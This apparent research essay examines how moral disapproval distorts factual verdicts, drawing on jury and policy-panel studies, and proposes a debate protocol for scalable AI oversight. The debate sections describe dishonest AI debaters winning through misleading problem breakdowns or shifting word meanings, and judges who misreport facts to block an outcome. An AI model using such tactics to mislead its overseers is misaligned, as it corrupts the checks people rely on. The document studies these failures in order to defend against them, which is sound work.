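Some philosophers go further and argue that whether a belief is justified can depend on its moral stakes as well as on the evidence, a view called moral encroachment. Suppose that nearly all the Black men at a party are waiters, and a guest concludes that a particular Black man is a waiter. The statistics may make this 90% likely, but defenders of moral encroachment say that the guest still isn't justified in believing it, because a mistake would wrong the man.

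The main objection is that moral stakes don't affect whether the belief is true. They give the guest a good reason to check before asking the man for a drink, but the belief is still 90% likely to be true. Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019) found that people were more sceptical about whether someone knew something when the stakes were higher. That is evidence about how people talk about knowledge, but it can't settle whether they are right.

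Even if moral encroachment is correct, moderate versions change only how much evidence a belief needs. They might justify requiring more evidence that an employee stole money, since a false accusation would wrong that person, but they wouldn't justify calling the claim less probable. They also offer little help to a judge who doubts that scientists can grow embryo models, because the belief that they can doesn't wrong anyone.

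### A rule for telling them apart

The threshold formula includes only the harm from mistakes. Some judges may also object to a correct "yes". A judge who opposes embryo research and expects a "yes" to bring it more funding would see "yes" as worse than "no" whether or not the claim is true, and would vote "no" even with complete proof. When both kinds of error do harm, a legitimate threshold is always below 100%, so enough evidence can always meet it.

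This suggests that values may affect a factual verdict if they make one kind of mistake worse for the people who will use the verdict, or if the question contains a partly evaluative word. By this rule, a judge is mixing factual and moral questions if a value changes the judge's probability estimate, makes the judge count the truth itself as a harm, or leads the judge to answer a question that nobody asked.

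The funding agency passes this test because it would still accept a claim that met its standard. A judge in a training run who demands 95% certainty about embryo models but only 50% about kidney tissue fails the test, because a wrong "yes" during training does no more damage in one case than in the other.

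## How courts and policy panels have tried to separate fact from value

Courts have long tried to stop jurors from using evidence about one question to answer another, and since the 1960s a few scientists have tried to do something similar for public policy. They have told people what to ignore, asked them separate written questions, withheld evidence until it was needed, and given the factual and moral questions to different people. In experiments, withholding evidence often changes verdicts, but telling people to ignore it tends to have little effect. It is much harder to show that any of these methods makes verdicts more accurate, because the cases in the experiments rarely have a right answer.

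### Telling jurors what to ignore

In an injury trial, the jury should decide liability from the defendant's conduct and compensation from the plaintiff's injuries. Psychologists call it "fusion" when evidence about one affects the decision on the other, as when jurors find a driver careless because the victim lost a leg. Fusion resembles mixing factual and moral questions, but the misused information is usually about how bad the harm was, not whether something was morally wrong. Applying research on fusion to moral disapproval is therefore an inference.

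The easiest remedy is an instruction from the trial judge. Matt Groebe, then a doctoral student in social psychology, describes in The Jury Expert a 1999 experiment by Hastie, Schkade and Payne about a railway that wanted to keep running trains despite an official ban. People who didn't know what happened next put the chance of an accident at 34% on average, compared with 59% among those who knew that a train had crashed and spilled toxins, even though the second group had been instructed to set the outcome aside. Carlson and Russo similarly found in 2001 that mock jurors interpreted new evidence to fit their existing beliefs after being warned not to.

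Some instructions may work better than others. In *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, Diamond and Casper studied a price-fixing case, in which the law triples the damages the jury awards. Jurors were more likely to follow the judge's instructions when they heard the reasons for them. Conklin (2023), in *I Knew It All Along*, also reports promising results for a preliminary instruction against hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was after learning that it happened.

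In 2001, Wissler, Rector and Saks studied instructions meant to prevent fusion, in which evidence relevant to one decision affects another. They distinguished two problems. Jurors may be confused about which evidence goes with which decision, or the evidence may bias them even when they know it is irrelevant. A good explanation could clear up the confusion, but there is less reason to expect it to remove the bias.

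### Special verdicts

American juries usually give a general verdict, such as "liable" or "not liable", without explaining it. In a special verdict, the jury instead answers written factual questions, and the trial judge applies the law to the answers. This is a kind of split verdict, except that the jurors don't state the final conclusion.

A general verdict can leave unclear which facts the jury found, as in the 1931 Supreme Court case *Gasoline Products*. *Bifurcation Unbound* (Gensler, 2000) explains that a lower court had ordered a second jury to reconsider only the damages for a broken contract. The Supreme Court refused to allow this because the first jury's verdict didn't establish the contract's terms or when the defendant had broken it. The second jury couldn't have calculated the damages without deciding those facts again.

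Courts have long rejected special verdicts in criminal cases, as Sood (2023) recounts in *Reaching a Verdict*. One reason is that a defendant has a constitutional right to have a jury, not a trial judge, make the final decision. Spanish juries avoid this difficulty because they vote on guilt as well as answering factual questions and giving brief reasons.

The best recent test is *Diverging Decisions* (2025), which reports two experiments about a maid who sued her former employer for defamation. He had told a country club manager that he suspected her of stealing jewellery, which later turned up in his house. In the first experiment, 267 people each decided the case alone. Some used a special form with four questions: whether he had made a defamatory statement, whether it had injured her, whether he had acted with malice or reckless disregard, and whether the statement was true. The maid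 won only if they answered yes to the first three questions and no to the last.

Only 49% of the 71 people given the special form found malice or recklessness, so the plaintiff can't have won with more than 49% of them. The overall totals imply that she won with at least 72% of the people who gave general verdicts. Asking some of the general-verdict group for written reasons, before or after the verdict, didn't remove the gap.

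In the second experiment, 49 juries listened to a 75-minute trial and deliberated over Zoom. Of the 27 juries that used a special form and gave reasons, 25 (93%) found the employer not liable, compared with 9 of the 22 juries (41%) that gave general verdicts. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because a general verdict had to be unanimous and the reported figures imply that 8 of those 22 juries failed to agree. Among juries that reached a decision, 93% of those using the special form and 64% of those giving general verdicts found the employer not liable, which is still a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

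One explanation is that people giving a general verdict sympathised with the maid and overlooked the requirement of malice, which the special form made its users consider. If so, the special form kept its users closer to the law. The researchers think these users probably didn't realise what verdict their answers would produce, and so couldn't make it match their overall view of the case. That could be an advantage, because it gave them less reason to distort their answers. It could also mean that they answered carelessly, without knowing that one question would decide the verdict. The experiment can't show which verdicts were better, because the case was deliberately ambiguous. Jurors who used the special form were more confident in their jury's verdict, but their confidence isn't evidence that the verdict was right.

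Other experiments on special verdicts have had mixed results. Wiggins and Breckler found in 1990 that special verdicts did not affect liability in a similar defamation case but raised the damages. In experiments by Sood, a sequence of questions led to more acquittals in one criminal case without improving people's understanding of the law. In another case, about a mercy killing, the questions changed how often people convicted the defendant of a lesser crime when he was Christian, but not when he was Muslim.

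*Diverging Decisions* describes a 2018 experiment by Liu in which judges decided mock cases designed to provoke negative feelings about a defendant. Giving reasons before the judgment substantially reduced the effect of emotion, but giving them afterwards did not. The order made no difference in the defamation case, possibly because that case aroused little emotion.

### Two-stage trials

In a two-stage trial, the jury hears evidence on one issue and decides it before hearing evidence on the next. American federal courts have been able to order this since 1938, usually to separate liability from damages. If the jury finds the defendant not liable, it never hears about the injuries in detail, so it doesn't need to ignore them.

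Zeisel and Callahan studied real injury cases in a federal court in Illinois in the early 1960s. Two-stage trials saved about 20% of trial time. Plaintiffs won or settled in 66% of ordinary trials and 44% of two-stage trials. But judges chose which cases to divide, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Horowitz and Bordens (1990) removed that problem by assigning 66 six-person mock juries to different versions of one trial. The juries listened to a four-hour recording, with slides, in which residents sued a chemical company over pollution that they said had caused rashes, high blood pressure and a fear of cancer. Some juries heard all the evidence together, and others heard it in stages. The researchers also varied how many issues each jury decided and in what order.

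*Be Careful What You Wish For* (Landsman, Diamond and colleagues, 1998) used a videotaped trial about beryllium, modelled on asbestos cases. It separated liability and ordinary compensation from punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Groebe's own experiment was about a town that employed no bridge operator in winter and was sued when a flood destroyed a bakery. The table shows how often people decided against the defendant in each experiment.

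| Case and decision | All evidence together | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical pollution: company liable | 100% | 74.3% |
| Chemical pollution: pollutants could cause such injuries | 85.4% | 68.6% |
| Chemical pollution: the same causal question, as the jury's only decision | 87.5% | 25% |
| Beryllium: company liable (people deciding alone) | 55.2% | 42.8% |
| Flooded bakery: town liable | 95% | 54% |

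The largest difference was on whether the pollutants could cause such injuries, a factual question on which the testimony was also most ambiguous. In their recorded deliberations, juries that had heard everything used evidence about the residents' injuries to decide it. This fits the pattern in real trials, where outside influences matter most when the evidence is close. But the groups were small. The percentages in that row would result if 7 of 8 juries and 2 of 8 juries had found for the residents.

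Horowitz and Bordens also had a rough check on accuracy. A panel of neutral professors had rated the evidence on liability as moderately favourable to the residents. Of the juries that heard only that evidence and decided only that issue, 62.5% found for the residents, which seems about right given the panel's rating. Juries that heard everything found for them more often, 87.5% or 100% of the time (Gensler gives both figures). This suggests that the two-stage trial corrected a bias instead of creating one, though the researchers thought the samples were too small for a firm conclusion.

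Two-stage trials could also hurt defendants by raising damages. In the pollution case, the average award was $429,000 in two-stage trials and $274,000 in ordinary ones. Juries with doubts about liability in the ordinary trials may have compromised by finding for the residents but awarding them less. In the beryllium case, dividing the trial raised average punitive damages from about $1.1 million to $4 million. When mock jurors in that case deliberated in groups, dividing the trial had no effect on liability verdicts, but it reduced the number of deadlocked juries. Jurors also didn't remember the evidence or the instructions more accurately.

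Research on having juries decide compensation and punitive damages in separate stages is mixed. *Compensating Plaintiffs and Punishing Defendants* (Greene, Woody and Winter, 2000) found that mock jurors didn't misuse the punitive evidence when the stages were combined, and that separating them raised punitive awards. In *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation* (Adams and Bourgeois, 2006), 59 mock juries decided one product-liability case. Separating the stages made compensation more consistent across juries and reduced extremely high awards. Consistent awards aren't necessarily accurate, but when juries give very different awards in the same case, most of those awards must be inaccurate.

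In the 1990s Edith Greene planned a study to compare three remedies for biasing information: warning jurors to stick to the relevant evidence, making them give reasons before they decided, and dividing the trial into stages. In 2005 Smith and Greene reported that defendants won more often in two-stage trials. They argued that dividing a trial works because it removes the biasing information, so jurors don't have to resist it.

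Groebe doubted that dividing the trial removes all hindsight bias, since jurors know that nobody sues over a flood that did no damage. To check, he asked a third group to decide in advance, as town councillors, whether the town should have to employ a bridge operator. Of this group, 41% said yes, not significantly different from the 54% who found the town liable in the two-stage trial. Groebe concluded that dividing the trial had eliminated hindsight bias. This conclusion is too strong, because the 13-point gap could be real even if the study was too small to detect it, and the councillors answered a different question from the jurors.

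All three groups gave similar estimates of how likely a preventable flood was, so knowing about the ruined bakery changed the verdict without detectably changing the estimate. This looks more like a change in the threshold for liability than a change in belief, although people may also have taken "liable" to mean that somebody should pay for the bakery.

In a second experiment, Groebe showed that imagination can replace the missing evidence. All participants read the two-stage version, without details of the damage. Some first read about a minor flood and wrote about the most likely damage to the bakery, while others read about a disastrous flood in Nashville and wrote about the worst possible damage. In the first group, 52% found the town liable, compared with 76% in the second. Similarly, a judge who hears no moral arguments about embryo models may still think of some.

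Withholding evidence can also deprive the jury of context it needs. In the 1980s, families in Woburn, Massachusetts, sued companies that they blamed for contaminating the town's wells and making people ill. The trial judge divided the case into three stages. According to *The Woburn Story*, the jury cleared one of the companies in the first stage, and the parties then settled. *The Argument Against Polyfurcation of Complex Trials* objects that the missing context made it harder for the jury to get the facts right. Research by Pennington and Hastie gives this objection some support. Mock jurors reached decisions more in line with the evidence when they heard it as a chronological story than when they heard it issue by issue.

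People also disagree about what a jury is for. Gensler notes that those who see the jury as a finder of facts usually support two-stage trials, while those who value its power to soften a harsh law usually oppose them. Many states once barred plaintiffs who were even slightly at fault from recovering anything. Juries got around this by finding for the plaintiff and reducing the award, which is much harder to do in a two-stage trial.

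### The Science Court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", later known as the Science Court, for public controversies in which experts disagreed about the facts. In 1976 a presidential task force he led published a plan for an experiment to test the idea. Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz (1993) reprinted the plan as *The Science Court Experiment*.

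The procedure resembled an AI debate. Each side would have a case manager, who would turn its position into statements of scientific fact. The opposing case manager could accept or challenge each statement. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the dispute, would hear cross-examination on the challenged statements. A referee would oversee the procedure. The court would then publish the unchallenged statements and the panel's opinions on the rest. Both would stand only until new evidence appeared.

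The panel would not recommend policies. Mazur, a sociologist who worked on the proposal, gave the example of nuclear power. Scientists might be well qualified to say how many cancers a given dose of radiation would cause, but they had no special wisdom about how many a society should accept in return for electricity.

Critics doubted that the court could separate facts from values so cleanly. Somebody has to choose which factual questions to ask, and that choice can favour one side. If the court ruled only on how many cancers a power station would cause, for instance, people might pay less attention to whether anyone needed the electricity. The factual answers could also depend on values. Nobody can directly observe the effect of very small doses of radiation, so scientists have to choose a method of extrapolating from larger ones, and a cautious scientist might choose the method that predicts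 more cancers. Rudner and Douglas had this kind of decision in mind, and scientists still have to make it when the court rules only on facts.

Another worry was that the public would treat the panel's opinion as final, both on the science and on what to do. One practical difficulty was that experts in a public dispute often phrase their claims too vaguely for opponents to refute, so a referee would have to get both sides to state something testable.

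The federal experiment never took place. Minnesota tried to use the idea in a bitter power line dispute in the late 1970s, but that hearing never took place either. Banks (1980) reviewed the proposal's history, and Sevier later returned to it in *Redesigning the Science Court* in response to unreliable forensic evidence. The Science Court therefore provides a detailed design for separating facts from values, but no evidence about whether it would have worked.

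### The Denver bullets

A different method was tried in a real dispute in the mid-1970s, when the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point bullets, which expand on impact. The police said the new bullets would be better at stopping an armed attacker, and opponents said they would cause worse injuries.

People in other American cities had the same argument. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a report from the period, complains that people were substituting emotion for reason. Opponents said that hollow-point bullets caused more severe wounds, endangered bystanders and broke the rules of war. Some medical examiners said they saw no difference in the wounds. Supporters replied that the traditional police bullet broke the rules of war too. Both sides mixed factual claims about wounds with claims about what was permissible under the rules of war when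 they argued about which bullet was better.

Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described their solution in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976). They identified three things that people cared about: how well a bullet stopped an attacker, how badly it injured the person it hit, and how much it threatened bystanders. Officials and citizens then judged how acceptable hypothetical bullets were, knowing only their scores on these criteria. The researchers calculated from these answers how much weight each person gave to each criterion. Separately, experts in ballistics and medicine rated real bullets on the same criteria, without deciding which bullet the city should use.

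A formula combined the two sets of judgments:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub> × stopping power + *w*<sub>2</sub> × mildness of injury + *w*<sub>3</sub> × safety of bystanders.

The experts supplied the ratings and the public supplied the weights, *w*. The following table illustrates this with invented ratings from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The police in the example put 70% of the weight on stopping power and 10% on mildness of injury, their critics do the reverse, and both put 20% on bystanders.

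| Bullet | Ratings (stopping, injury, bystanders) | Police score | Critics' score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old round-nosed | 30, 60, 40 | 35 | 53 | 43 |
| First hollow-point | 80, 20, 60 | 70 | 34 | 53 |
| Second hollow-point | 65, 65, 70 | 66 | 66 | 67 |

The police and their critics will never agree if they argue only about the first two bullets. The critics like the third bullet best, and it is almost as good for the police as the first hollow-point. Both sides could accept it without changing their values, provided someone notices that it exists.

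In Denver, Hammond and Adelman gave the three criteria equal weight. The best-scoring bullet was a hollow-point that was better than the old bullet at stopping an attacker and no more harmful. The city council accepted it, and the police adopted it.

The method succeeded, but the case was easier than it may appear. A new bullet that is better than the old one on one criterion and no worse on the others will rank above it whatever weights people choose, so the useful discovery was mostly factual. If every effective bullet had also caused terrible wounds, the weights would have decided the result, and the losing side would have had more reason to reject them.

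The researchers also made value judgements before anyone assigned weights, when they chose and defined the three criteria. They measured injury roughly by the chance that a man shot in the torso would die within two weeks, which leaves out someone who survives but never walks again. Equal weights are a value judgement too, even though they look neutral. The experts' ratings were also uncertain, and a single score doesn't show this. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, later argued that policymakers neglect the available methods for coping with uncertainty in scientific judgments.

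Unlike a jury instruction, the Denver method didn't require anyone to separate facts from values in their own head. An expert who hated hollow-point bullets could still have exaggerated the injuries they cause, but only in a rating that other experts could check.

### When a panel's answers don't add up

A panel can contradict itself even if every judge keeps the factual and moral questions perfectly separate. Suppose three judges consider whether scientists should make embryo models, and all agree that the answer is "yes" only if doing so is both possible and acceptable.

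| | Is it possible? | Is it acceptable? | Should they do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the panel finds by separate two-to-one votes that making the models is possible, that it is acceptable, and that scientists shouldn't do it.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986, using the example of a court that had to decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant had broken it. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) traces how the philosopher Philip Pettit extended their "doctrinal paradox" to groups in general. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting, and discussed the result further in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004).

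List and Pettit proved that no rule for turning individual answers into group answers on connected questions like these can always give a complete and consistent set of answers while meeting certain conditions. The rule must work for every combination of consistent opinions, count all judges equally, and settle every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

A panel therefore cannot meet every requirement, and most proposals drop the last one. The panel can vote on the two premises and deduce the conclusion, which gives "yes" here, or vote only on the conclusion, which gives "no" but leaves it without an agreed reason. Neither method is obviously right, so whoever runs the panel should choose one before seeing the votes.

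The contradiction arises in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%, if each of three judges is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views. It can be far more common in large panels. If 60% of judges answer "yes" to each premise and the two answers are unrelated, only 36% accept both, so a large panel will almost always accept each premise and reject the conclusion.

Deducing the conclusion from the premises also gives judges a reason to misreport the facts. The second judge thinks the models are possible but wrong, and under this rule the panel will approve the research. If that judge falsely answers "no" to the factual question, there is no longer a majority who say the models are possible, and the panel rejects the research.

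Mixing factual and moral questions can even hide the contradiction. If disapproval led the second judge to sincerely believe that the models were impossible, the panel would find by two to one that they were impossible and by two to one that scientists shouldn't make them. Its answers would now be consistent, but the factual one would be wrong.

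## Debate protocols that ask the two questions separately

A debate protocol can separate the question of what is possible from the question of what is acceptable, and record an answer to each. Moral objections then go in the second answer, and a developer can reward debaters based on the factual answer alone. But a judge's disapproval can still affect the factual answer, so the protocol also needs rules about what the factual judge reads and knows. The protocol below is a proposal. Researchers have tried or suggested several of its parts, but none of the debate experiments described so far used the whole protocol.

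### A two-part protocol

1. Divide the question. The developer writes one factual question and one moral question, and defines the terms they share.
2. Debate the factual question. The judge sees no moral arguments.
3. Record a probability. The judge says how likely the factual claim is, and nobody can revise the figure later.
4. Debate the moral question with the factual result fixed. A new judge decides whether the action would be acceptable if the factual claim were true, and neither debater may reopen the facts.
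5. Combine the answers by a rule that the developer announced at the start.

Suppose the question is whether scientists should make embryo models. The developer divides it into "Can scientists grow a structure that mimics a human embryo, without sperm or egg?" and "If they can, is it acceptable to do so to study failed pregnancies?" The combined answer will be "yes" if the factual judge's probability is above 50% and the moral judge finds the work acceptable. The factual judge says 80%, and the moral judge says the work is wrong. The combined answer is therefore "no", but readers of the record can see that the objection was moral. In training, the debater who argued that the models are possible would still earn 0.80 for the factual part, whereas under a single verdict that debater would earn nothing.

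Assuming the claim is true in step 4 doesn't suit every case. If the research would use up donated tissue, a judge might accept it if it had an 80% chance of success but reject it if it had a 10% chance, so the judge needs the recorded probability.

Combining the answers can also go wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing protocols for splitting up hard tasks, including debate, may fail because they have no good way to aggregate correlated evidence. Here, a close resemblance to real embryos is evidence that the technique works and, for some people, also the reason to object. Suppose a developer puts the chance that the models are possible at 70% and the chance that they are acceptable at 50%. The chance that both are true is 35% if the two are independent, but otherwise it could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

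### Matching the rules to the error

The table lists the kinds of mixing or threshold shift that each design choice would probably reduce. These are inferences from the psychology and jury research, because nobody has compared the choices in a debate.

| Design choice | Belief shift | Threshold shift | Question substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label claims as factual or moral | Slightly | No | Yes |
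| Let debaters challenge moral replies | Partly | No | Yes |
| Hide the purpose from the factual judge | Partly | Yes | Slightly |
| Use different judges for each part | Slightly | Partly | Partly |
| Ask for a probability | No | Yes | Slightly |

Each statement can be labeled factual or moral to determine which judge sees it. "No other laboratory has repeated the result" would go to the factual judge, and "scientists can't treat life this way" to the moral judge. Whoever applies the labels has to decide whether "can't" means "are unable to" or "shouldn't", which helps to prevent question substitution. But a debater can put moral content into factual wording. "Many people who work with these structures find them disturbing" is a factual claim, and it might sway a judge who already had doubts. The developer could remove it as irrelevant. "The structures closely resemble human embryos" may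 disturb the judge just as much, but the developer would have to keep it because it bears on whether the technique works.

A judge can also score different qualities separately, but this does little to keep factual and moral questions apart if the judge then adds the scores together. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), a model judge gives each participant up to five points for each of eight qualities, such as factual grounding, clarity and the relevance of its premises, and adds them up. A moral reply to a factual claim should lose points for relevance, but it can lose only 5 out of 40 that way, and a vivid reply could regain some of those points on clarity.

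**Challenges.** *Writeup* describes debate rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in 2019. Each debater raises objections to the other's argument, and the other concedes or challenges each one. A debater could object that a reply makes a moral point when the claim is factual. The debaters should settle this objection before the judge reads the reply, since jurors are bad at ignoring what they have heard.

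UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* goes further and lets a debater overrule the judge. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on questions where he expects the judge to be wrong, up to a small share, ε, of all questions. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds even when that share of the answers is wrong.

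This rule protects against false statements that a biased judge would accept. It doesn't help when Alice correctly argues that embryo models are possible and a judge who dislikes the research rejects her claim. Bob's power then makes it even harder for Alice to win. The developer would also need to run a second debate in which Alice argues that the models are impossible and Bob overrules the biased answers that help her. If Alice lost both debates, the developer would have no verdict, which is better than a wrong one.

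A reader of the UK AISI post objected that Bob could use his whole allowance on one narrow subject. For example, if 0.1% of all questions are about embryos and ε is 1%, he can overrule every answer about embryos. It is also unclear how to set ε where nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to estimate the error rate by giving some questions to larger teams of experts. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful, then lower it a little.

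UK AISI has also suggested letting debaters block types of claims that people tend to misjudge. *Can we trust the judge* proposes, but does not test, a third AI that would hide risky claims or show them with a warning. This AI would be trained on data from psychology experiments. According to the proposal, it might flag too much or miss subtle manipulation. In a debate about embryo models, an AI that blocked everything likely to upset the judge would also block some of the best evidence that the technique works.

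**Hiding the purpose** of the factual question, such as a funding decision that depends on the answer, gives the judge less reason to demand extra proof or, like Sood and Darley's participants, to find whatever facts would lead to the result they want. But the judge may guess the purpose, and hiding it doesn't help if the judge objects to the technique itself. The developer could replace "embryo model" with "structure grown from stem cells", but a judge who doesn't know what the structure should look like can't tell whether anyone has made it.

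A protocol can give the factual and moral questions to different judges. In the research on children left alone, asking people to rate the mother's conduct seemed to increase the bias in their estimates of danger, and using separate judges avoids that problem. The participants studied by Van Bavel and colleagues switched easily between moral and practical ratings, which favours using one judge for both. But their moral ratings were faster and more extreme, so a judge who considers both questions at once might settle the moral one first. Separate judges don't remove the bias completely, because a factual judge who disapproves of embryo research will still disapprove when nobody asks. The moral judge may also privately doubt the factual result and call the work unacceptable because it seems like a waste of money.

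Judges can report a probability, as Jeffrey proposed, which leaves the choice of threshold to whoever uses the verdict. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), did something similar when they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. But reporting a probability doesn't correct a belief shift, and a cautious judge may build a safety margin into the number.

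*Can we trust the judge* would have judges rate each subclaim, and would then measure how well they tell true claims from false ones with a statistic from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false claims that the judge accepts. The measure *d*′ is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a share into standard deviations. This measure could miss a moral bias completely. A judge who accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones has a *d*′ of about 2. If disapproval lowers those rates to 50% and 2.3%, *d*′ is still about 2, although the judge now rejects half of all true claims. To detect the bias, researchers would need to compare each rate between subjects that judges dislike and subjects that they don't.

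### Who divides the question

A debater who chooses how to divide a problem can win without making a false statement. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in a misleading way, so that individually true claims led to a wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack this breakdown than when they presented their own case, so the rules let both debaters build an argument and attack the other's.

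A debater can also use a word in two senses. Suppose that in the factual debate "embryo model" means any cluster of cells with some features of an embryo, but in the moral debate it means something that could develop into a baby. The factual judge rightly says scientists can make one, the moral judge says making one is wrong, and anyone who combines the two answers ends up condemning something nobody has made. UK AISI worries about this in recursive debates, where human judges see only the smallest subclaims and may never notice that a term has changed meaning.

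Barnes and colleagues address ambiguity through cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen what comes later, so it can't tailor its answer to it. The honest debater could ask the copy from the factual debate whether an embryo model has to be able to develop into a baby, and quote the answer to the moral judge. This works for AI systems because developers can save and restore them, but experiments with human debaters can only approximate it.

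In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one debater, the prover, divides the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability. The prover then picks a probability to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. An estimator who suspects a trick division can give many of the parts low probabilities without finding the exact flaw, but an honest prover must then find a division whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in those probabilities. That requirement gives some protection against slightly biased judging. It would help much less against the moral terms in the earlier examples, because even the smaller one lowers a probability of 50% to 31%.

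The simplest safeguard is for the developer to split the debate question into a factual question and a moral one before either debater knows which side it will argue. But a developer who also has moral views could write a factual question that is unusually hard to answer "yes".

### Debating the labels

Debaters will sometimes disagree about whether a claim is factual or moral. A debater that calls embryo models "unnatural" may mean that they don't occur in nature or that nobody should make them. In principle, the debaters can argue about this in front of a judge as they would about any other claim. The rules in *Writeup* allow this because a challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.

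In *Writeup*, whoever wins the new round wins the entire debate, so a debate about whether scientists can make embryo models could depend on how the word "unnatural" is labeled. That rule should change so that a ruling on a label only decides which judge sees the claim.

Resolving disputes over labels can take too long. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to reach the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes. If a debate contains 12 claims, the debaters dispute a third of the labels, and each dispute takes 5 minutes, the disputes alone take 20 minutes. Voudouris and colleagues count limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and a developer who needs thousands of verdicts can't easily triple the time each one takes.

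Complexity theory is more encouraging. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then checks that step's result against its two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps this takes at most log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps, so the judge's work grows very slowly with the length of the argument. But the proof assumes that each step has a right answer and that the judge checks it correctly. A word like "unnatural" may not have a right label, and the judge's moral views could affect the ruling.

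Requiring the debater to rewrite the claim would usually take less work than holding a full debate. The debater could choose "these structures don't form outside a laboratory", which goes to the factual judge, or "nobody should make these structures", which goes to the moral judge. If the debater refuses to choose, neither judge sees the claim. The developer could keep full debates for claims that the debaters can't rewrite, and impose a small penalty for a failed challenge. If the penalty equals the reward for a successful challenge, a challenge is worth making only when it is more likely than not to succeed.

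### Panels and shared disapproval

A panel could vote on the whole question or on each part. In the two-part protocol, separate panels answer the two questions and the developer's rule determines the conclusion, so nobody votes on the conclusion and the panels can't contradict it. A factual judge who wants to stop the research can still lie about the facts. Suppose five judges report probabilities of 80%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 0%, the last from a judge trying to block the work. The average is 61%, but the median is 75%, so a developer who expects this kind of lying should use the median.

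Taking the median won't help if most possible judges have the same bias, because adding judges then makes the wrong answer more likely. For example, 70% of possible judges might disapprove of embryo research strongly enough to put the probability at 45%, while the rest put it at 80%. If the developer picks judges at random, a single judge gives the lower answer 70% of the time. The median of a panel of 5 gives it 84% of the time, and the median of a panel of 25 does so 98% of the time.

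Choosing equal numbers of people who approve and disapprove would reduce the bias, but would cancel it only if approval distorted judgement by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the people who approve are unbiased, averaging the two groups' log-odds removes only half the bias and gives a probability of about 64%. The gap between the groups may be more useful than the average, because it shows the developer that moral views could be affecting the answer.

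Using a panel of different language models may add little diversity of judgment. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well three-model juries judged whether answers were correct, using all ten possible combinations of five of its models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes. If models also share moral leanings, a jury would do little to remove them.

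Discussion among varied judges has had better results. In seven-member panels that mixed models and personas, Carro and colleagues found that outvoted judges who held the mistaken general view switched to the right answer 27.8% of the time, while those who held the correct view abandoned it 11.1% of the time. Uniform panels showed the reverse pattern. But the researchers had assigned these beliefs, and judges may be harder to talk out of a real moral objection.

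### Letting the AI systems settle the facts

If a judge's disapproval distorts the factual verdict, one option is to give the judge less to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest between debaters with a joint search for the right answer. Two models start with different answers. In each turn, each model looks for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After at most five turns, a weaker model reads the discussion and judges.

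On 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. The improvement is less impressive given that judges who read separate arguments from the two models, with no discussion, were right 57.0% of the time. Always following the stronger model in each pair would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time, though a real supervisor might not know which model was stronger. The method helped the weakest judges most, while the stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

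The judge had little influence over the result. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge model accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Such a judge would rarely let its own disapproval change a factual verdict, but it also wouldn't correct a moral bias that the two models shared. Jiang and colleagues call a wrong consensus an "agreement trap", and assume the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Debate is supposed to work even when the debaters can't be trusted, so a developer who uses this method to avoid the judge's bias gives up much of the reason for holding a debate.

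Looking for the crux could still help within the two-part protocol. If both debaters agree that scientists can grow embryo models and disagree only about whether they should, the developer can skip the factual debate. Jiang and colleagues used only questions with a right answer, so they didn't test whether AI models can reliably tell a factual crux from a moral one.

### A direct test

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists "moral blind spots" among ways human judges could introduce systematic error. It asks whether confidence weighting, pooled ratings, discussion or more time to reflect would improve supervision, and calls for trials with people of debate protocols, including prover-estimator debate. It does not list separating factual from moral answers as a problem, but an experiment on that would fit among the trials.

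All the judges in such an experiment would read the same debate about whether a laboratory can grow a certain structure from stem cells. The only difference would be whether the structure is for a hospital studying failed pregnancies or for a company that would set it in resin and sell it as jewellery. The same laboratory would do the work in both versions, so judges would have no reason to think it less skilled in one than in the other.

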